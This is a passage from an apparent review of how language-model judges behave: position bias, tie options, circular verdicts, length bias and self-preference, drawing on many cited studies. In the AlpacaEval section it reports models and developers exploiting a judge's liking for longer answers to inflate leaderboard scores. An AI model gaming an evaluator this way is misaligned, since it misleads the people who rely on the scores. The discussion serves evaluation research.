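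The indifference view can be tested by allowing ties. If a model repeats a letter because the question doesn't let it call the options equal, it should stop once it can. Locked pairs, where the model picks the same letter in both orders, should become ties in both orders, and the other pairs should keep their winners. The most direct evidence comes from pairwise judges, so it applies only by analogy to choices between states of the world.

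The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 could declare a tie, and they did so when the answers were identical. When the answers were only similar, the judges often favoured the one in a particular position, and GPT-4 gave plausible reasons for contradictory verdicts. Those reasons may be rationalisations, which Mazeika also noticed in a few cases where models chose two options equally often. But a judge that found the answers equal could have declared a tie.

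Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo and found that allowing ties increased both position bias and the likelihood of circular verdicts.

Zarei and colleagues provide the most informative comparison, because the same four judges compared the same summaries with and without an "Equal" option. The table shows how often the result changed when the order was reversed, including cases where the judge called the summaries equal in only one order.

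| Judge | Article first, forced choice | Article first, "Equal" allowed | Summaries first, forced choice | Summaries first, "Equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 37.7% | 45.9% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 39.2% | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 38.6% | 23.7% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 69.8% | 32.7% | 30.8% |

When judges had the option to call a tie, disagreement between the orders rose in six of the eight settings. Outright reversals, in which the same slot won both times, fell in seven of the eight, so the option prevented some reversals. It also created new inconsistencies, because judges often called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other.

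The full results for GPT-5-mini, with the article first, are far from the prediction in the last column, where every reversal under forced choice becomes a stable tie and nothing else changes.

| Result over both orders | Forced choice | "Equal" allowed | If every reversal had meant "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same summary wins twice | 72.9% | 48.2% | 72.9% |
| The same slot wins twice | 27.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
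| Equal in one order only | – | 26.4% | 0% |
| Equal in both orders | – | 12.6% | 27.1% |

With the new option, reversals fell by 14.3 percentage points and consistent winners by 24.7. The option therefore drew more from pairs where the judge had seemed to have a stable view than from pairs decided by position. These are net changes, so some pairs may have moved in the opposite direction.

The indifference view does not explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 favored one slot more strongly when it could have reported a tie. With the article first, it called only one of 1,200 pairs equal in either order. Yet adding the tie option raised its disagreement rate from 53.2% to 69.8% and the share of its verdicts for the first slot from 75.6% to 84.5%.

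Ties and flips also tended to occur on different pairs. For the three judges that used the tie option, Zarei and colleagues found that pairs of summaries called equal in both orders were noticeably more similar than pairs with a winner in both orders. Under forced choice, pairs that flipped were hardly more similar than pairs that didn't. If ties and flips both expressed indifference, one would expect them to occur on much the same pairs.

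The "Equal" option worked much better when the judges wrote an analysis before choosing. In this version of the experiment, they assessed one quality at a time, such as fluency or informativeness. Together, the analysis and the option reduced disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same qualities without either. The judges called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons, and chose the same slot both times in only 2% to 10%. Even DeepSeek, which had ignored the option before, called the summaries equal in both orders in about 59% of comparisons when the article came first.

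Most of the remaining flips were on informativeness. For GPT-5-mini with the summaries first, the same slot won in both orders on 20.3% of pairs for informativeness and on none for fluency. Two well-written summaries can be equally fluent, and the judge marked them as ties. But when each summary includes a fact the other omits, the judge must decide which fact matters more. Position still influenced that decision when a tie was allowed, which looks more like difficulty comparing the summaries than like valuing them equally.

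This evidence counts against treating every locked choice as a tie. Models tend to pick the same letter in both orders when the options are equal, but also when the options are hard to compare, when position bias outweighs a weak preference, and sometimes when they haven't considered the options at all. Averaging over the two orders assigns 50% in all of these cases, which is correct only when the options are equal.

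For preferences about states of the world, the closest test is by Khan and colleagues. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries once that option was available, which fits the indifference view better than any of the judges' results. But its forced ratings had still ranked the countries after averaging, so a model may choose a tie option when it has a weak preference as well as when it has none.

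## Whether circular verdicts remain after the order is corrected

A judge that always picks the first answer can produce a circle among three answers, regardless of their content. When the judge also sees each pair in the opposite order, the tie rule turns all three results into ties and the circle disappears.

If all three verdicts in a circle reverse when the answers are shown in the opposite order, the circle adds no information about the model beyond those reversals. A circle that remains after the swap would be more interesting, because the judge would be choosing by content and still not producing a ranking.

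### How the slot makes circles and ties

Position bias can produce circular verdicts even when it doesn't decide every comparison. Suppose answer A has an advantage of 1 over B, B has an advantage of 1 over C, and A has an advantage of 2 over C. The answer shown first gets a fixed bonus, and the judge picks the answer with the higher total.

| Bonus for the first slot | One random order per pair | Both orders, with the tie rule |
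|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Always the ranking A, B, C | Always the ranking A, B, C |
| Between 1 and 2 | A circle 25% of the time | A ties B, B ties C, A beats C |
| More than 2 | A circle 25% of the time | All three tie |

With a bonus of 1.5, A beats C in either order, and the slot decides the other two pairs. If B comes before A and C comes before B, then B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, which is a circle. Random orders produce that arrangement a quarter of the time. With a bonus above 2, the slot decides all three pairs, and random orders again produce circles a quarter of the time, the same rate as coin tosses.

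In the last column of the middle row, the tie rule has removed the circle, but the ties are not transitive, since A ties B and B ties C but A still beats C. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce described this pattern in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). His example was a long row of coffee cups, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups but, given the first and the last, clearly prefers one of the two. In a semiorder, an option is preferred only if its advantage exceeds some threshold.

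A judge that adds a constant bonus to the answer in one slot produces this pattern under the tie rule, because any two answers whose quality differs by less than the bonus are tied. Intransitive ties are therefore compatible with a single scale of quality, but circular verdicts under the same rule are not.

Swap-and-average avoids the odd ties. If the judge gives scores, averaging recovers the advantages of 1, 1 and 2, however large the bonus is. If the researcher averages probabilities instead, and the advantages and bonus are in log-odds, A beats B 65% of the time, and B beats C equally often. On a single scale, A should then beat C 78% of the time, but the average is 80%, so averaging has created a little soft intransitivity even though the ranking is right.

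### Two judges from 2023

Xu and colleagues published the most detailed study of these effects in February 2025. They used the 805 instructions from the AlpacaEval leaderboard and answers from 20 models. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo had to choose between two answers, and the researchers recorded the probability each judge gave to its choice. They asked twice in each order and averaged the results.

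The paper's hard measure takes three models' answers to one instruction and checks whether the three results fit a ranking. An average between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. Three comparisons with three possible results each can come out in 27 ways, of which 13 are rankings (some with ties) and 14 are not. Two of those 14 are circles, and the other 12 involve a tie. The paper's printed list of inconsistent patterns includes two consistent rankings, but this must be a misprint, since counting them would have produced much higher rates.

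A judge that picked win, loss or tie at random would fail this test 52% of the time, so the 25% chance rate for circles is the wrong baseline here. That rate applies to a second count in the paper's appendix, which drops the tie band, so almost all the failures left are circles.

| Strength of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, all violations | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, all violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
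|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far above B, B far above C | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| A far above B, B close to C | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| A close to B, B far above C | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were least transitive when the models being compared were close in strength, but even then circular verdicts were only about a ninth as common as they would be by chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks far worse with the tie band, but removing the band lowers its rate of intransitive verdicts from over 20% to 2% or less.

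That fall doesn't make GPT-3.5-Turbo a good judge. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the answers affected at least one of its three verdicts, so most of its averages were near 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined the preferences that remained. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never give circular verdicts, even if it often chose the worse answer.

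The soft measure uses the probabilities themselves. Xu and colleagues predict how often A should beat B from the results of A against C and B against C, do the same for the other two pairs, and measure the distance between prediction and result. A score of 0 means a perfect fit. GPT-4-Turbo's score rose from 0.112 when the compared models were far apart to 0.143 when they were close, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's was about 0.26 throughout. As written, the formula calculates the distances before averaging, so order effects may not cancel. That could explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo had a high soft score but so few circular verdicts.

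### Where no verdict depended on the order

To separate position bias from other causes, Xu and colleagues selected the instructions on which each of the three pairs had the same winner in both orders. They did this for the three closely matched models, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge with several different prompts. Some of the prompts included a checklist of yes-or-no questions written for that instruction.

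| Prompt | Instructions unaffected by order | Circles among these | Circles among the other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 1 | 22 |
| Checklist | 227 | 0 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 1 | 46 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 268 | 5 | 47 |

They conclude that position bias is not the only cause of intransitivity, and that GPT-4-Turbo's criteria for comparing answers are themselves intransitive. The first claim is probably right, but the evidence for the second is weak. With the standard prompt, one instruction in 217 produced a circular verdict that answer order can't explain.

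Swapping also reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity by 17% to 44% compared with judging each pair once in a random order, with the smallest reduction for the closely matched trio. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping made intransitivity slightly more common. Its random-order verdicts depended mostly on the slot each answer was in, which produces circular verdicts. Swapping turned those verdicts into averages near 50%, many of which fell inside the tie band and produced intransitive ties instead.

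### From single verdicts to a leaderboard

Xu and colleagues found no circles in the 20 models' overall win rates across all 805 instructions. When they used one randomly chosen order and a single reply for each comparison, a circle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Soft intransitivity remained even after swapping the order of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. If the verdicts fit a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo's answers would also have won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's, but they won 72%.

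A small difference like this can reorder a leaderboard that compares every model with one baseline. Xu and colleagues made 20 such leaderboards, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank on all 20, and pairs of leaderboards agreed on the exact rank of 61% of the models on average. Matching exact ranks is a strict test, since two neighbours trading places counts as two changes.

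These shifts can occur even if the judge is consistent. If it ranks three models A, B, C on a third of the questions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest, the overall win rates form a circle, just as three criteria can produce a circle on a single question. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, with questions in place of voters. Less extreme mixtures produce soft intransitivity. If one model is better at coding and another at writing, each model's win rate will depend on its opponent even if the judge is reliable.

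Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and the Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores. This way, no single opponent has much influence on a model's rank. After correcting for answer length, they compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which come from human votes. The round robin raised the Spearman correlation from 95.0% to 96.4%. It also raised the Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order, from 82.1% to 86.3%. The Kendall increase means that the number of model pairs in the wrong order fell from about 17 to 13 out of 190.

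The gain is modest, and a full round robin requires many comparisons. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that requires fewer, because it matches each new model only with opponents near its apparent level. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a new model would need five opponents instead of 19, and the resulting rankings were almost as close to the human ranking as those from the full round robin. Both tournaments average the judge's contradictions over more opponents, but neither makes the judge more transitive.

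### Ties in newer tests

The tie rule accounts for most of the intransitivity in later studies. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 3 12B, compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the study counted a pair as a tie if a judge's verdict changed when the order was swapped.

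The share of circular triples rounded to 0.0% for every judge on both sets of texts. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would have produced circular triples 3.1% of the time under the same rule. Luce's pattern, in which A ties B and B ties C but A and C differ, made up 3.6% to 29.3% of triples. Its frequency closely followed the rate of order flips, and the correlation between that rate and intransitivity overall was 0.93.

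A third pattern, in which A beats B and B beats C but A and C tie, can't occur in a semiorder. It was below 1% for every judge except GPT-5.4-nano, which reached 4.9% on the essays. This may be noise, since Brocai and Becker couldn't make the OpenAI models fully deterministic.

Intransitivity also predicted accuracy poorly. Gemma 3 4B had the highest intransitivity rate on both sets, but its ranking of the essays matched the human ratings about as well as GPT-5.4-mini's, with correlations of 0.668 and 0.674. Its errors were mostly between texts of similar quality, where a mistake hardly changes the ranking.

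The tie rule also discards information. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) compared it with a method that adds the judge's probabilities for each verdict across both orders. Suppose a judge gives A 70%, B 20% and a tie 10% in one order, then A 40%, B 55% and a tie 5% in the other. The tie rule records a tie because the winner changed. Adding the probabilities gives A 110, B 75 and a tie 15, so the other method records a win for A.

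| Judge | Sets of four answers with a violation, tie rule | Sets of four answers with a violation, added probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 1.9% |

About three quarters of the violations disappeared for every judge, and agreement with the human-checked results also rose, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. In many of the recorded ties, the judge evidently had a slight preference that fitted the rest of the ranking.

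Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report "non-transitivity" of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, a large Alibaba model. This alarming figure needs the same care, because it is a share of answers, not of triples. They draw an arrow between each pair of answers, pointing both ways, as a tie, if the verdict changed with the order. An answer counts as non-transitive if it belongs to a group of three or more in which following the arrows can lead from any answer to any other, unless all of them tie. If a judge ties each of seven answers with its neighbours in quality and ranks every other pair correctly, the two-way arrows link all seven, so the score is 100% even though the verdicts contain no circle.

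Training a judge on cleaner data can make its verdicts more transitive without noticeably increasing its agreement with people. Yu and colleagues removed about a fifth of their training verdicts, those that conflicted with a ranking, and their measure of non-transitivity fell from 64.28% to 50.50%. Agreement with people rose by 0.6 percentage points. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, added errors to a set of human choices and then repaired the contradictions in it. Training on the repaired data raised the share of five-answer sets without a circle from 91.9% to 95.4%, but agreement with people went from 70.3% to 70.1%.

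### How much the order flips leave unexplained

Feng and colleagues also measured consistency across all 30 verdicts a judge gave on each question (15 pairs in both orders). Their score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Every order flip requires at least one change, so most of the score comes from flips already counted in the flip rate. Subtracting the flips from the published average scores leaves the changes needed only because verdicts on different pairs conflict.

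| Judge, hard set | Changes needed per question | Changes required by flips | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 6.70 | 6.54 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.87 | 8.60 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.08 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.76 | 6.90 | 0.86 |
| People | 6.52 | 4.98 | 1.54 |

The remainder was below one verdict in 30 for all 13 models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest. On the easy set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a remainder of about 0.01, or one extra change per hundred questions. People had a larger remainder than any model on the hard set, but theirs includes disagreements between people.

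The hard-set figures probably understate the conflict. When a judge picks the same slot in both orders, one of the two verdicts has to be changed whichever answer is ranked higher. A judge with many of these flips therefore leaves many ways to build a ranking that fits its other verdicts. The easy set has fewer flips, so it is better evidence that circular verdicts are rare once the order is accounted for.

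### Reasoning and circles

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict often made it less transitive. Liu and colleagues sampled sets of five summaries and measured the share without circular verdicts. For ten models giving direct verdicts, this share ranged from 82.5% to 96.2%. With step-by-step reasoning, it fell for every model, to between 42.6% and 82.3%. Random verdicts would leave 11.7% of such sets without a circle.

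These models were also sensitive to order. They gave the same direct verdict in both orders on only 53% to 78% of pairs, so position bias may have caused some of the circular verdicts. It can also hide them, because a judge that always picks the first summary will produce no circular verdicts if the summaries are always shown in a fixed sequence. Mistral-7B had one of the highest transitivity scores, at 95.1%, although its verdict changed on 40% of pairs when the order was swapped.

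The other studies' results are similar, at least for older or smaller judges. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive to order but raised the number of circles from 23 to 47. Wang, Song and colleagues found violations in 44.6% of sets of four for a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, compared with 20.3% for the ordinary version. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge.

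In Feng and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120b improved with more reasoning, which suggests that reasoning is not harmful in general. But their score consists mostly of order flips, so the improvement doesn't show that circular verdicts became rarer.

### Explanations for the remaining circles

Near-ties are part of the explanation. In Xu and colleagues' data, intransitivity peaked where the three models had almost the same win rate. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that researchers who study voting have long known circles to be common among nearly equal alternatives. But near-ties can't make a circle by themselves. If A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C, an accurate judge still ranks them A, B, C. Near-ties only make it easy for some other influence to reverse a verdict.

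If circular verdicts occur mainly among near-ties, the judge may well have preferences but be unable to distinguish small differences, as in Luce's semiorders. A single scale would still describe its clear choices. It is less certain that the judge is indifferent when differences fall below the threshold. In *TrustJudge*, adding the probabilities recovered consistent leanings from many recorded ties, which suggests weak preferences that position bias had outweighed. Those leanings may be for quality, or for something as simple as length.

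Leftover randomness could be the other influence, and a small amount would be enough. If a judge has a true ranking of three answers but gets each verdict wrong 3% of the time at random, it produces a circle on 2.9% of triples, about the highest rate that Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo. Liu and colleagues found that models that gave the same verdict more often when they repeated a comparison were also more transitive. Such circles would not be evidence about a model's preferences, and most would disappear if the judge repeated the comparisons enough times.

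The most consequential explanation is that the judge weighs several criteria differently from pair to pair. Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) demonstrated this in people. He offered a series of gambles, each with a slightly larger prize and slightly worse odds than the last. Between neighbouring gambles, some participants ignored the small difference in odds and took the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the difference was too big to ignore, so they chose the safer one, which completed a circle. A judge could likewise choose the livelier of two equally accurate answers, but choose the more accurate one when one answer contains more errors.

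Such circles would depend on the content of the answers. They would return when the test was repeated, and swapping the order of the answers would not remove them. They would also count against part of each main view. The model would be responding to the answers in a regular way, so it would be wrong to say it had no preferences of any kind. But no single set of scores could represent those preferences, so averaging over the order would not reveal a hidden ranking.

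Feng and colleagues believe that judges change their criteria in this way, and call it "situational preference". They had each judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair. Order flips fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. This is good evidence that fixed criteria reduce flips but poor evidence about circles, because if the total fell by less than the flips did, the remainder must have grown. If shifting criteria were the main cause, Xu and colleagues' checklists should also have reduced the number of circles, but it stayed at 23.

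The best evidence that randomness does not fully explain circular verdicts comes from a task other than judging answers. Chawla and colleagues had models make forced choices repeatedly and tested a stricter condition than the absence of circles. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than sampling noise around a single ranking would produce, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

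Many of those violations are not circles, however, and some may be compatible with a single scale. The test assumes that every option is equally noisy. In the Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues used for choices between outcomes, each option has its own variance. If A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5, A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time. But A beats C only 75% of the time, because A's value varies so much. This breaks the rule even though the averages rank A above B and B above C.

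GPT-OSS 20B also gave some truly circular verdicts in the moral dilemmas. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking fits those choices, whatever the variances. Chawla and colleagues' mixture of rankings could produce them, much as majority votes can be circular in Condorcet's paradox even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

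A model can contradict itself in this way without having conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to switch between treating Denver as the third-largest of 50 US cities and as the 41st. Triples that included Denver broke the rule 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. Liu and colleagues found circles even when models judged which of two events came first. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 2 7B avoided them in only 40.5% of sets of five events. Events have a factual order, so these circles must come from mistakes, and circular verdicts about answer quality could come from the same kind of mistake.

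## Whether favouring long or self-written answers is an error or a taste

A judge that always picked the longer of two answers would pass every consistency check described so far. Unlike position, which is part of the presentation, length and style are features of the answers themselves, so they don't change when the order does. Judging in both orders therefore doesn't stop a judge from favouring long answers or its own writing. If any known bias of these judges is a preference rather than an error, it is probably one of these two.

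Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, define a bias as a systematic change in the verdict caused by something irrelevant to the task, while the quality of the answers stays the same. They distinguish this from an ordinary error, in which the judge misjudges quality because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. They treat both position and length as irrelevant. Hardly anyone would dispute this for position. But someone who wants a thorough explanation may reasonably count extra detail as part of an answer's quality, so whether a preference for length is a bias depends on what the extra words contain.

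### Padding and detail

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer longer answers when the extra words add nothing new. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that included a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%).

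Few readers want an answer that says everything twice, so verdicts favouring one are hard to defend as judgments of quality. The judge seems to be using length as a shortcut for judging content, since a list of ten items usually does contain more than a list of five.

Ordinary answers are harder to interpret. When the judges in Zarei and colleagues' study compared news summaries of uncontrolled length, the longer one won about 74% of decided pairs, and the winner was on average 13 or 14 words longer than the loser. Those extra words could have included another fact, so the longer summary may have deserved to win. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won about 57%. Limiting the length removed both the extra words and any facts in them, so the drop doesn't show whether the judges had preferred the length or the facts.

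Zhou and colleagues tried to set length against quality by taking pairs that people had already judged and having a model lengthen the worse answer and trim the better one. GPT-3.5 got 66.0% of the pairs it had originally judged correctly wrong after the rewriting. The figure was 30.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the trimmed answers may have lost something useful. To guard against this, the researchers kept only pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human choice, but Gemini may have its own preferences.

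### Estimating the verdict at equal length

The AlpacaEval leaderboard ranks models by how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, picks their answers over its own. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a developer could exploit the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

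They then estimated what the judge would have decided if both answers had been equally long. They fitted a regression to the leaderboard's verdicts, in which the log-odds that model *m* beats the baseline *b* on instruction *x* are the sum of three terms:

- *θ*<sub>m</sub> − *θ*<sub>b</sub>, the difference in general ability
- *φ* tanh(Δ/*s*), the effect of length, where Δ is the difference in length and *s* its standard deviation
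- (*ψ*<sub>m</sub> − *ψ*<sub>b</sub>)*γ*<sub>x</sub>, an adjustment for the difficulty of the instruction.

The function tanh levels off, so the length term is nearly the same for a long answer and a very long one. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and keep the other two. If those two add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.7, the model wins 57% of the time on the ordinary leaderboard, but its corrected win rate is 40%.

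The table shows win rates for four models with each style of answer.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
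| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

Most of the gain from wordiness disappeared. Three of the models still did worse when concise, possibly because they left out things worth including.

The correction also brought the leaderboard closer to human opinion. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is moderate (p = 0.07).

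This kind of estimate describes hypothetical answers, and it can be badly wrong. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the resulting losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced this to 12.2%.

### Whose taste for length

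AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people had shown similar biases on its data. Zarei and colleagues cite research in which people rated longer summaries more highly. Developers train models on human choices, so a judge could have learned that people tend to prefer longer answers. If so, its preference for the longer answer is an estimate of human taste, and may be a good one for ordinary answers.

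The estimate becomes unreliable once developers optimise their models for the judge. Dubois and colleagues concluded that AI systems could exploit the leaderboard's tendency to favour long answers in ways that would probably not work on people. The models that fell furthest after the correction were open ones trained with human feedback, as one would expect if their developers had been optimising for the leaderboard.

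The closer match with Chatbot Arena suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than the visitors did. The visitors may still have given it some weight, and removing only part of the effect might have matched their votes even better. If so, the preference for longer answers came from people, and the judge's error was to exaggerate it.

Newer judges do not fit that account. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. They had GPT-4 Turbo pad one answer at a time, and told the judges in the prompt not to let length influence the decision. The table shows how padding changed an answer's share of the verdicts, in percentage points.

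| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |

GPT-3.5 still chose an answer more often when it was padded, while all five judges from 2026 chose it less often. The 2026 judges' figures in the first column are small because these judges rejected the worse answer almost every time even before it was padded, so padding could hardly make it lose more often.

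Language models used as judges therefore do not inevitably favour longer answers. The reason for the reversal is unknown because the models' training data are not public. It is also unclear whether the newer judges are making a mistake. Their verdicts changed with length even though they were told to ignore it. But padding can make an answer harder to follow, so a judge that marks down a padded answer may be responding to clarity.

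### Favouring one's own answers

Zheng and colleagues also compared the win rates that judges and people gave each chatbot. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both judges also favoured some other chatbots, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers had too little data to conclude that the judges were biased towards their own answers. They said a controlled experiment was difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

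A small comparison by Dubois and colleagues suggests that the effect of self-preference on a leaderboard can be modest. They ranked five models using GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and the order was the same each time. Claude preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own, and Mistral preferred both rivals' answers to its own.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reported a much larger effect. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in both orders, and averaged the results. GPT-4 agreed with visitors' votes 94.5% of the time when they had chosen its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had chosen the other model's. The difference, 0.52, was the highest self-preference score of the eight. Three judges had negative scores, meaning they underrated their own answers.

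However, this score can be high even for a fair judge. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and visitors vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. They cast 860 votes for GPT-4, of which 855 are correct, and 140 against it, of which 45 are correct. A judge that always picks the better answer agrees with 99% of the first group and 32% of the second, so its self-preference score is 0.67. In the real data, visitors preferred GPT-4's answer 88% of the time, so some of GPT-4's score probably reflects the quality of its answers.

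One of the examples in the paper looks like a difference in taste. A user asks for a list of "the blue items" without saying which items. GPT-3.5 lists some blue things, while GPT-4 first explains that it can't see the user's surroundings. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues consider both answers high quality.

### Recognition and familiarity

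A model might favour its own writing because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with summaries that people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model wrote of 2,000 news articles. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one from another source, and asked it in one task which was better and in another which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

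In every pair of models, each model favoured its own summaries more than the other model did. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, a GPT-3.5 judge with the same standards would prefer its own 40% of the time. In the experiment, the two shares always added up to more than 100%. This shows that the judges have different standards, but neither has to be wrong, since each may write summaries to the same taste it judges by.

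The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a trained model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell along the same line.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Position bias could also explain it. Before training, GPT-3.5 reversed 58% of its preferences when the summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 reversed 89%. When a model reverses its choice, averaging over the two orders gives a score near 50% on either task. Any training that taught the models to attend to the text instead of its position could therefore have moved both scores away from 50% together.

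A judge may favour its own answers because they are familiar, without recognising them as its own. Wataoka and colleagues measured the perplexity of each answer, which is low when the text is predictable to a model. Most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. For four of the six, the effect was about the same whether the judge or another model had written the answer. A model's own answers tend to be predictable to it, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference. They couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the highest self-preference score.

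Style seems to account for part of self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's verdicts on its own answers with reference verdicts from three other models. Rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, according to a summary in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026). But because the reference verdicts also come from models, a taste that all the models share would not show up as a bias.

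### A liking that models share

Żatuchin found evidence of such a taste by re-analysing a 2025 experiment. Laurito and colleagues had collected descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, with one description of each item by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders.

GPT-4 might often choose its own descriptions only because every model favours them. Żatuchin therefore compared how often models chose their own descriptions with how often they chose one another's. Every model appears equally often as a writer and as a chooser, so differences in writing skill and in how much models favour machine-written text cancel out, leaving the models' preference for their own text.

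| Material | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Premium, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |
| All three | – | – | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |

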